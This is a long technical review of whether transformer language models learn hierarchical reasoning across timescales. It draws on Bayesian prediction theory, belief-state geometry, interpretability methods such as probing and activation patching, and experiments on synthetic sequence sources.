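# Whether transformers learn hierarchical reasoning across timescales, and how to test the claim beyond one model

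## What the claim says and the tools used to test it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Nearly all current models are transformers, an architecture from 2017, and they are first trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. "Hierarchical reasoning across timescales" is a claim about what a network learns from this training. According to the claim, a model predicts from nearby cues when those are enough, uses the structure of the whole document or a plan when it can, and so reasons over short and long stretches of text at once.

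No canonical paper states the claim in those words. People have assembled it from the theory of prediction, experiments on artificial sequences, and studies of planning inside language models. These bodies of work support rather different conclusions, which are easy to confuse.

### Inside a next-token predictor

Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, a next-token predictor computes p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every token in its vocabulary. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) puts the vocabulary size of large models at roughly 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower −log p of the token that actually comes next in the text. To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The training loss adds up over all positions in a document, and later positions can read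 from earlier ones. Training could therefore favor computations at one position that help predict tokens at later positions, even though each position is scored only on the next token.

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

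h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream after attention has added its part. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at that position and every earlier one, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a mix of those positions' contents in those proportions. The MLP, a small network, then works on each position separately. A fact from 2,000 tokens ago can therefore reach the current prediction only through attention, and once there it stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

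For example, if the context is A B C A B, the likely next token is C. In a two-layer model that researchers have analysed, a "previous-token head" copies each token's identity into the next position, so C's position contains information about B. In the second layer, an "induction head" at the later B matches that information, attends to C and raises its probability. A subset of components that together carry out a behaviour like this is called a circuit.

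### Near cues, distant cues and goals

A local strategy predicts the next token from the last few tokens or another nearby cue, while a global strategy uses information spread over the whole context or a goal further ahead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates rhyme with the couplet "He saw a carrot and had to grab it / His hunger was like a ...". To predict "a" in the second line, a model needs little more than the preceding word, "like". But "rabbit" has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense with "carrot", twelve words back.

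The timescale of a piece of information is the number of tokens over which it stays relevant. In the couplet, the word "like" matters for a token or two, and the sound of "grab it" matters until the rhyme is complete. The fact that the text is light verse matters throughout. It is a slow variable, meaning a hidden property of the sequence that rarely or never changes, such as a document's topic or author. Hierarchical reasoning is computation in which a slow variable or a plan governs the choice of faster steps. The couplet would be an example if a representation of "rabbit" as the line's planned last word caused the model to choose "hunger" and "starving".

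Timescales also appear in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on a given input. Researchers often use an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to break an activation down into features, which are directions that ideally each correspond to one concept. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that gives each feature a memory and learns how long that memory should last. In both models studied, the faster half of the features were easier to explain from the text around a single token than the slowest 1% were. A slow feature is a natural candidate for a slow variable, but its persistence alone doesn't show how the model uses it.

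### Four claims of rising strength

The general claim bundles together four narrower ones:

1. Distant dependence: the output depends on information far back in the context.
2. Slow variables: the model represents properties that persist across the text.
3. Switching: the model changes its strategy with the information available.
4. Planning: a representation of something later shapes the steps that lead to it.

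Distant dependence is the easiest to check, since one can alter or hide early text and see whether the prediction changes. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how often distant text matters. They took passages whose next token a model predicted correctly and confidently, hid all but the last 32 tokens, and uncovered more until the right token again led its nearest competitor by at least 0.2 in probability. With three models of seven or eight billion parameters and texts of up to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of passages needed at most the last 96 tokens. This figure somewhat overstates how often local context is enough, because the selection drops every token the models got wrong, and a short context can preserve the top guess while changing the rest of the distribution. When they required the whole distribution to match closely, a larger share of passages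 needed nearly all of their context.

A transformer's predictions can depend on distant tokens without the model tracking any slowly changing variable. For example, if a phone number appeared 2,000 tokens ago and its first digits come up again, an induction circuit can copy the rest without the model representing what the document is about.

Prediction theory has an exact notion of what a model might represent about slow variables, called a belief state. This is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer, having seen the context, assigns to the hidden states of the source. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found belief states represented linearly in the residual stream, with information about the future beyond the next token. But a model can represent a slow variable and still follow one rule throughout. *Generalization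 Bounds* gives the example of a scene in a bar, where a predictor that sees only the last words has no information about the setting and may continue with "three course menu". A predictor that does represent the setting could simply add the same bonus to the score of "beer" at every position, whatever the last words were, without ever changing strategy.

Switching strategies does not require a plan. A crude rhyming system could write its second line from grammar and the last few words, and use "grab it" to find a rhyme only when the line is long enough to end. Its strategy would change at the last word, but that word would not have influenced the ones before it. Such a system might do decently. *What's the plan?* (2026) argues that limited planning is enough for passable rhythm and rhyme, and points to earlier poetry generators that used fairly simple tools.

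Planning needs a stricter definition, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish two kinds. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later token or concept causes the model to produce it, more than one step ahead. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that accommodates it. Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a representation of Austin may form at "Texas" and cause "Austin" two tokens later, but the model would have produced "is" anyway, so the planning is only forward. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar requirement: a feature must encode the future token, and subtracting it must change the next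 token and at least one of those in between. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, altered the model's features for the rhyme word at the line break, which changed both the last word and the words leading to it.

The list is ordered from modest to ambitious, but the later items do not always imply the earlier ones. For example, everything in the accountant sentence happens within eight words, so a model can plan without any distant dependence.

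### Four accounts of apparent switching

A model's output might follow nearby words in one passage and the theme of the document in another. Several mechanisms could produce this apparent change of strategy.

The model may be a purely local predictor. Documents repeat themselves, and recent words often reveal the topic, so a predictor that sees only a few dozen tokens can seem to follow the whole document. An n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short token sequences, is the clearest example. Based on the figures from Vakilian and colleagues, such a predictor could do well on much of ordinary text, but would fail on much of the fifth or quarter of passages that need more than 96 tokens of context.

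Or one fixed computation may weigh all the evidence, as Bayes' rule does. Suppose the document's theme favours "beer" over "menu" by 4 to 1, independently of the nearby words. Where the nearby words are neutral, the theme raises the probability of "beer" from 50% to 80%. Where they favour "menu" by 100 to 1, the theme raises it only from about 1% to about 4%. The same rule can therefore make the theme seem to matter much more in one place than in another.

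*Learning Source Structure* (2026) reports a transformer that behaves like this. When a token first occurred in a sequence, the transformer had no counts of what usually follows it and could use only statistics of the whole sequence. In one such test, it beat uniform guessing by 0.793 bits, compared with 0.799 for the exact Bayesian answer. On a control source, where global statistics carried no information, its gain was close to zero. Judged by its outputs alone, this is textbook switching, and a single formula describes it.

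A discrete gate would consist of two separate mechanisms and a component that determines which of them sets the output. There is little evidence for such a gate. The closest example in the survey by Barez and colleagues comes from transformers trained on synthetic data, which learned either to pick up associations from the context or to recall them from their weights, depending on how the data were distributed. When a few classes were common and many were rare, one model could do both. This doesn't show that a gate exists, because the two mechanisms may just add their outputs.

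The remaining explanation is that the model plans. In that case, the document's goal affects the output through a representation of something the model has yet to write, and the output looks globally organized wherever the words lead up to that later content.

A trained transformer applies the same weights to every input, so its computation is always fixed in a trivial sense. These accounts disagree about whether different components determine the output on different inputs, and whether any component represents a later target. Researchers can rarely settle these questions from outputs alone, so they examine the model's internals.

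### Probes, patching, steering and ablation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation and W and b are learned parameters. If the probe correctly predicts the topic of unseen documents, the activations contain information about topic in an easily extracted form. To check that the probe has not just memorised its examples, researchers train it again on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels to get the probe's selectivity.

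Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one saved from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The model normally completes the second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, overwriting the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information to redirect the answer.

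The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give different results. If an output needs two components jointly, restoring either alone has no effect, but corrupting either breaks the output. If either component is enough, corrupting only one has no effect. Real models have such redundancy in "backup heads", which take over when the usual head is disabled. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda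 cite found that backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that results vary with the metric and the method of corruption.

Steering adds a direction to the activations, h + αv, to push the output towards chosen content. The direction v is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A consistent change in output is evidence that the direction can influence the behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the model normally produces it. As Barez and colleagues warn, the added direction may act through a pathway that has little to do with the usual mechanism. A direction from one model may also fail in another, since even two models with the same training recipe can differ if they start from different random starting points (seeds).

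Ablation removes a component or feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see whether the behaviour depends on it. It is less precise than patching, because zeroing an activation in the Colosseum sentence removes both the landmark and the information that the sentence is in English. Ideally, removing a proposed circuit eliminates the behaviour, and keeping only that circuit preserves it. Small circuits seldom meet both conditions, and Barez and colleagues say circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

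### Decodable information and used information

A probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the model's output. Components keep adding to the residual stream, so the vector at any position holds information left from earlier processing along with whatever attention has brought in. A probe can use any direction in that vector, including those that later layers don't respond to.

The probe may also be detecting something other than the property being tested. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of grammatical category, which a probe can get simply by recognising individual words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that a powerful enough probe may use surface patterns to work out a property that the model never represented. Probes for future text can also succeed when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always outputs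 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, from which a probe could read off many tokens in advance.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model. Amnesic probing removes the direction w that a probe has found from the activation h, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and measures the effect on the model's performance. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes work that removed parts of speech and syntactic relations this way and concluded that probes do not always identify features the model uses. A drop in performance suggests that the information mattered, provided the removal did not damage something else. If performance does not drop, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

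Probes can detect information that doesn't affect a model's answer and miss information that does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the answer, though probes recovered little there.

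In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) searched three families of language models for planning sites, which are positions and layers whose activation causally determines a later planned token. Each family is a set of models from one developer that share a design but differ in size. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest model of every family, but patching activations there substantially redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B.

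## Why an optimal predictor would weigh near and distant evidence

### Averaging over hidden causes

Every text has causes that a reader does not observe directly, such as its author, topic and genre. A predictor that knew them would make better guesses about the next token, and one that doesn't know them can infer them from the text so far. Let c be the context, x the next token and z a hidden cause. Then

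p(x | c) = Σ_z p(x | z, c) · p(z | c).

Here p(x | z, c) is the probability that x comes next if z is the cause, and p(z | c) is the posterior, the probability of cause z given the context. Σ_z adds up the products for all possible causes. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two factors "condition on the latent" and "infer latent", where a latent is a hidden variable.

Near and distant words tend to affect different factors. The last few words restrict what can come next for almost any author or topic, so they mostly affect p(x | z, c). A word 2,000 tokens earlier usually matters because it is more likely under some topics than others, so it changes p(z | c).

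The formula holds for any source, and the training loss makes it relevant to language models. If the true distribution of the next token is p and the model outputs q, the average loss, −log q(x) averaged over p, equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q. No predictor can reduce the entropy, and the divergence, which measures mismatch, is zero only when q equals p. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must therefore output exactly the average in the formula, whatever its internal mechanism.

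*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to explain how a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In this account, the hidden cause is a document-level concept, such as the tendency of short biographies to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. As examples are added, the weight of the wrong concepts relative to the right one shrinks roughly exponentially. Real documents rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, as the prompt does, so the concepts must differ by enough to outweigh this mismatch. The proof also assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly.

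### A change of answer without a change of method

A small example shows how such a predictor behaves when near and distant evidence conflict. Suppose a fair coin toss selects source A or source B, and the selected source emits every token in the sequence. Each token is 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Before each token, the predictor also receives a local cue that matches the coming token 60% of the time and, given that token, is independent of everything else. The source is a slow variable because it stays fixed for the whole sequence, while each cue helps predict only the next token.

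Each 1 in the history multiplies the odds on A by 7/3, and each 0 divides them by the same amount. So only the surplus of 1s over 0s counts, and the first token of the sequence carries as much weight as the latest. The history alone then gives P(1) = 0.7 · P(A) + 0.3 · P(B). A cue of 0 multiplies the odds on 1 by 0.4/0.6.

| Net 1s in the history | P(source is A) | P(1) from history alone | P(1) when the cue is 0 |
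|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

In the row with two net 1s, the odds on A are 49 to 9, so P(A) is about 0.84 and P(1) is about 0.64 before the cue. The odds on a 1 are then 1.76 to 1. The cue cuts them to 1.17 to 1, which lowers P(1) to 0.54.

The favoured answer changes from 0 to 1 when the net number of 1s rises from one to two. The predictor does the same computation in every row, so this change does not show that it switched from the local cue to the global history, although someone who recorded only the top answer might conclude that it had.

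The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of P(1)/P(0), because independent pieces of evidence add. The cue contributes −0.41 in every row. The history contributes 0, 0.32, 0.57 and 0.71, and the answer flips once the history outweighs the cue. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of this kind to language models and found that steadily accumulating evidence in the context can suddenly change the output.

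A predictor that actually switches would use only the cue until the history contains two net 1s, and only the history from then on. Its prediction flips at the same point as the Bayesian predictor's, but its probabilities are 0.40, 0.40, 0.64 and 0.67, so an experimenter who recorded probabilities could tell the two apart. Even a perfect match with the Bayesian column would not identify the mechanism, because two separate components could each compute one contribution and add it to the output.

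The flip also depends on how reliable the cue is. The history can never raise P(1) above 0.7, however long it is. If the cue matched the next token more than 70% of the time, an optimal predictor's top answer would always follow the cue, and the predictor would seem to use only local evidence to anyone who recorded only that answer.

### Belief states

In the example, the predictor only has to keep a running count. Most sources have internal states that change over time, so the order of the tokens matters. The standard model of such a source is a hidden Markov model (HMM). It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

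Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out the phase of the cycle. Before the observer sees any token, each phase has probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It was either the fixed 1 or the random bit, which is 1 only half the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the random bit comes next. If the second token is also 1, that token must have been the random bit, and the observer knows the phase from then on.

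These probabilities over hidden states are the belief state. Write it as a row of numbers η, and let T(x) be the table whose entry in row i, column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After a token x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing by the bottom term makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule again, applied one token at a time.

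A belief state can contain more than the next-token probabilities. After reading 0 1, the observer of the cycle knows that a random bit comes next. After reading 1 0, the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The chance of a 1 is 50% in both cases, but only in the first is the token after that certain to be 0. A predictor that merged the two contexts would predict the next token just as well, but the one after it less well. For recurrent networks, which carry only an internal state from one token to the next, it has been proved that optimal prediction requires keeping all such distinctions. A transformer can reread earlier positions, so Shai and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis to test for transformers.

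The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models whose belief states they could calculate. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each of its belief states is a set of three probabilities, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the true belief states recovered the fractal, including on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

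Experiments on Mess3 can't show whether a transformer represents beliefs or only next-token predictions, because each determines the other. A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² for distances between next-token probabilities was only 0.31. The belief geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

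### Constrained updates in attention

The exact update is recursive, since each belief state depends on the previous one, but attention reads all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what one attention layer can compute under this constraint, and compared the result with one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. With π for the average distribution over hidden states, the constrained belief at position d is

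r = π + Σ_s [P(S_d | x_s) − π],

where S_d is the hidden state at position d and the sum runs over the tokens x_s up to that position. Each token adds its own correction, as if it were the only token that the observer had seen.

In Mess3, these corrections shrink with distance. If the source moves to each of the other two states with probability m, a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3m at each step. With m = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and a token ten steps back retains about 0.25% of its original influence. The trained attention weights followed this decay, and so reflected the source's timescale, and they hardly depended on which tokens were present. For a hidden state that never changes, as in the A-or-B example, the factor would be 1 and distance would make no difference.

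Adding separate corrections only approximates Bayes' rule. In the A-or-B example, a single 1 raises the probability of A by 0.2, so three would raise it from 0.5 to 1.1, which is impossible. The exact answer is 0.93. In the trained transformers, the representation after attention was a different fractal from the true one, and the next MLP transformed it into nearly the true one. Piotrowski and colleagues also found that in deeper models the later layers refine the constrained beliefs further.

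The architecture can also limit how closely a transformer matches the optimal predictor. When m exceeds 1/3, the factor is negative, so a token's influence changes sign with every step. Attention weights can't be negative, and transformers with a single attention head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. A second head solved the problem by supplying the negative contributions.

### Which source, and in what state

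A training corpus contains many sources, and each document usually comes from only one. Such a mixture is non-ergodic, meaning that even a very long sequence shows the statistics of only one source. A predictor has to infer which source it is reading and what state that source is in. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, worked out what this requires of an optimal predictor.

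Suppose the predictor gives source i the weight wᵢ and has a belief state ηᵢ about where source i would be if it were the active one. The full belief state is then the list w₁η₁, w₂η₂ and so on. When token x arrives, each ηᵢ changes by the ordinary update, as if the other sources did not exist. The weights change by

wᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(x),

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that source i, with belief ηᵢ, assigned to x. If one source gave the token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.25, the odds between them double in favour of the first.

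An optimal predictor makes inferences at two timescales. Within a source like Mess3, the state keeps changing and old tokens soon stop mattering, but evidence about which source is active accumulates over the whole sequence. The next-token prediction is the sum of wᵢpᵢ(x) over all sources, where wᵢ is the probability that source i is active and pᵢ(x) is the probability that source i assigns to token x. The slowly changing weights wᵢ therefore determine how much each source's faster-changing prediction counts.

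Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a mixture of two Mess3 sources with different settings. Each sequence stayed with one source for 127 tokens, and both sources used the same three tokens, so no single token identified the source. The full belief has five dimensions, while the next-token probabilities have two. A linear map from the residual stream recovered the full belief on new contexts with an R² of about 0.985, against 0.45 for an untrained network. The activations formed two cones, one for each source, and each cone narrowed towards a point as evidence built up against its source.

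The transformer had therefore learned to represent a slow variable together with a faster one, although it was trained only to predict the next token. This is good evidence for the second of the four claims, that models represent slow variables, but it doesn't establish switching, because a single update rule produces both levels. Optimal prediction also doesn't require this geometry. Ray and colleagues note that a network could store the same information as one belief per source plus a separate record of the sources' weights, and that the cones appeared most cleanly when training started from small network weights.

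A regression also cannot show that the model uses the weights. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested this by intervention in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on mixtures of three sources, such as three biased dice or three Markov chains (sources in which each token depends only on the one before). In the middle layers, each source had its own vector, and the hidden state was close to a weighted average of the three, plus a part for the current token. The weights tracked the Bayesian posterior as the context grew. When the researchers replaced these weights with random ones, the outputs moved towards the mixture of the three sources' predictions given by the new weights. For the Markov chains, the KL divergence between the outputs and that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

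### Where training can fall short of the optimum

The Bayesian argument describes the predictor with the lowest possible loss. Training may not find that predictor, and the incentive to track a slow variable can be weak. In the A-or-B example, the average loss with the cue alone is 0.97 bits per token, and knowing the source would lower it to 0.86. If the cue were right 95% of the time, knowing the source would lower the loss only from 0.29 bits to 0.26. The better the nearby cues, the less tracking the source can reduce the loss. On some artificial planning tasks, training never finds the global strategy.

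Low loss doesn't show what happens inside the model either. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the random-bits source perfectly without a linear representation of its belief states. Yan and colleagues trained a transformer to near-optimal loss on balanced strings of brackets scattered among random tokens. Predicting the remaining brackets requires only the number that have appeared and the number still open, but the transformer represented the exact sequence of brackets so far. In a related result from small experiments, Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with the same training loss.

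Some shortfalls come from the architecture, because optimal updating takes one step per token while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a small transformer trained on HMM sequences of 20 tokens. Up to that length, the entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 tokens and 0.0288 at 50. These errors are still small, and they grew smoothly past the training length. But the error at 30 tokens was more than a hundred times the average within the first 20, so what the model had learned carried over to longer sequences only approximately. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites earlier work indicating that recurrent networks may learn certain HMMs better than transformers do.

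The training data can also determine which mechanism a model learns. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, three common sources made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare sources shared the rest. With few rare sources, the model treated every new sequence as if it came from a source it had already seen. With many, it also learned to predict sources absent from training by directly using statistics of the context. The amount of data for each rare source drove this change. When the researchers added sources but kept that amount constant, the change did not occur within the range they could test.

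The model used separate parts of its activations for the two kinds of source. Removing the directions that represented the common sources eliminated at least 84% of the model's gain from context on those sources, and at most 13% on unfamiliar ones. Removing a different set of directions eliminated 85–100% of the gain on unfamiliar sources and at most 4% on the common ones. This is stronger evidence for two mechanisms than any flip in output could be, but it doesn't identify a gate, because the experiment did not test for a component that chooses between the mechanisms.

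Most of these results come from small transformers tested on the same sources they were trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six openly available language models with roughly two to nine billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000-token strings of letters generated by 40 HMMs, most of them new designs unlikely to be in its training data. Prediction error fell quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. The researchers think the models first worked out the structure of the source and then mainly tracked its state. Linear probes on the later tokens recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

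Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five tokens. On most sources, readouts trained on the intermediate layers did better than the model's final output, so the activations contained useful information that the output did not fully reflect. A model can therefore have a near-optimal belief state and still predict no better than a local strategy.

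Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the belief states at the last ten positions. The predictions shifted towards those the new beliefs implied, while injecting random beliefs had no such effect. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the intervention changed both at once. The shift may have come entirely from the next-token part, and it remains unresolved whether the rest of the belief state influences the models' predictions at later positions.

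## Experiments on artificial sequences with known structure

To test whether a model switches to global information when local information runs out, an experimenter needs to know how much each kind helps predict a given token. The experimenter can calculate this for sequences from a source they designed, but not for natural text.

### When a token appears for the first time

*Learning Source Structure* contains the most direct test. Its main source is a Markov chain over 64 tokens, so each token has a row of 64 probabilities for the next token. Every sequence gets a new "base law", which makes some tokens common and others rare, and each row is the base law multiplied by its own random factors. The depth, L, controls how much the rows differ. At L = 0 every row equals the base law, and as L rises each row concentrates on fewer tokens.

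Suppose token 41 first appears at position 64. Nothing has followed it yet, but the tokens seen so far give some information about the base law, which all rows share. A uniform guess has a log loss of log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and the researchers measured how much each predictor reduced that loss. At L = 1, the transformer reduced it by the 0.793 bits mentioned earlier, averaged over the 59 test sequences with a new token at that position, and the exact Bayesian predictor reduced it by 0.799 bits. The transformer had eight layers and 25.8 million parameters, and a second training run came at least as close to the Bayesian value.

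In the control source, the rows share no base law, so the rest of the sequence doesn't help predict what follows a new token. The transformer predicted almost uniformly there, losing at most about 0.0005 bits compared with a uniform guess. A simple predictor that gives higher probability to frequent tokens lost between 0.07 and 0.41 bits. But the control transformer was a separate model, with two layers and about 544,000 parameters, trained once on the control source. The comparison therefore shows that training fits a model's computation to its source, but not that a single model turns a global strategy on and off.

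L = 1 is also an easy case, since the simple frequency predictor came within 0.05 bits of Bayes, capturing about 94% of the possible gain. At L = 8, the frequency predictor fell 0.211 bits short, with a standard error of 0.049, while the two transformer runs fell short by 0.012 and 0.007 bits. The L = 8 result is better evidence that the transformer had learned to infer the base law and was doing more than counting.

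Another experiment in the paper holds the model fixed and varies the sequence. When a token comes up again, a predictor can copy what followed it last time. This pays at L = 3, where each token has its own favourite successors. At L = 0, past successors are coincidence. To measure what a transformer gained from the order of the tokens, the researchers trained a twin on the same sequences with everything after the first token shuffled. The twin could learn frequencies but not successions. They trained two such pairs, with four layers and about 3.5 million parameters per model, and compared the gain with that of Bayesian predictors with and without access to the order. The first pair gave these gains, in bits per token:

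| Tokens seen | L = 0, Bayes | L = 0, transformer | L = 3, Bayes | L = 3, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.064 | −0.085 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 32 | −0.031 | −0.067 | 0.183 | 0.184 |

After 1,024 tokens, the transformer gained 0.88 bits from copying at L = 3 and lost only 0.004 bits at L = 0. By then each token had had about 16 successors on average, so a predictor that still relied on them at L = 0 would have lost much more. The same weights therefore used past successors heavily at L = 3 and hardly at all at L = 0. This is the behaviour the switching claim describes, but it developed gradually, and one Bayesian rule predicts both cases. The transformer was also slower than the Bayesian predictor to stop copying. After 32 tokens at L = 0, it lost about twice as many bits from copying as the Bayesian predictor did.

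To test how a transformer responds when a slow variable changes partway through a sequence, the researchers used a source much like the A-or-B example, a coin that produces a 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 117,000 parameters on sequences in which the probability never changed, then tested it on sequences in which the probability went from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tokens. After another 128 tokens, the old and new evidence roughly cancel, and the Bayesian predictor, which assumes a constant coin, has a loss 0.569 bits per token higher than a predictor that knows the current probability. The transformer's loss was 0.598 bits per token higher. A local strategy would have adapted within a few dozen tokens, but the transformer kept weighing all the evidence, as its training had favoured, even though the recent tokens clearly conflicted with the older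 ones.

Finding some global structure also takes a larger network. In another artificial source, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of hidden coordinates, and the assignment changes with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of a Bayesian predictor that does not model the pairing is 0.124 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the sequence's parameters. For a Bayesian predictor that models the pairing, the gap is 0.038 bits. Two-layer transformers had gaps of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, so they behaved as if the pairing did not exist. Eight-layer transformers had a gap of 0.040 bits in both runs. Quadrupling the training data barely helped the two-layer models.

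### Recall against learned statistics

The strategy a transformer learns also depends on its training. After "Anna gives a book to", the next word might be "the", because "to the" is a common pair in English, but "Bob" may be a better guess if Bob has already appeared in the text. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, studied this conflict in an artificial language. Each sentence contains a trigger word followed by an output word, and ends with the trigger again. The correct next word is a generic word with probability α, and otherwise the output word from earlier in the sentence.

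They proved that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can make the best possible predictions on this task. After enough training, the attention layer predicts the recalled word, the feed-forward layer predicts the generic one, and the model adds their scores. The model doesn't need a gate to choose between them, because the best prediction always assigns probability α to the generic word and 1 − α to the recalled word. The proofs apply to transformers whose weights have a prescribed form. They also give an example in which ordinary gradient descent on unrestricted attention weights converges to a different solution.

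Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, gave a transformer more strategies to choose from. They generated between 4 and 2,048 random Markov chains, usually with ten states, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states, each from one chain. A predictor can use either the frequency of each state or the record of which state followed which. It can also either recall the chains from training or estimate everything from the sequence in front of it. This gives four strategies:

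| | State frequencies | Transitions between states |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall training chains** | Weights each known chain by how well it fits the frequencies, then averages their predictions | Weights each known chain by how well it fits the transitions, then averages their predictions |
| **Estimate from the context** | Predicts each state in proportion to its frequency so far | Predicts what has usually followed the current state |

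Suppose the current state is 3, and earlier in the sequence 7 followed it three times and 2 followed it once. The bottom-right strategy adds one to each count and gives 7 a probability of (1 + 3)/(10 + 4), or about 29%. If the context as a whole clearly matches a training chain in which 7 follows 3 with a probability of 60%, the top-right strategy gives 60%. Recalling a training chain is therefore better on familiar chains, especially when the context is short, but can be badly wrong on new ones.

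To identify which strategy a model used, Park and colleagues shuffled the context, which destroys the transitions but keeps the frequencies. They also tested whether the model's predictions on a new chain were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of fresh ones. Models trained on few chains ended up recalling them, while those trained on many estimated from the context. Near the boundary, at 64 or 128 chains, a model would learn to estimate transitions and then slowly go back to recall, so its performance on new chains improved and then got worse. The loss on familiar chains fell smoothly throughout and barely reflected the change.

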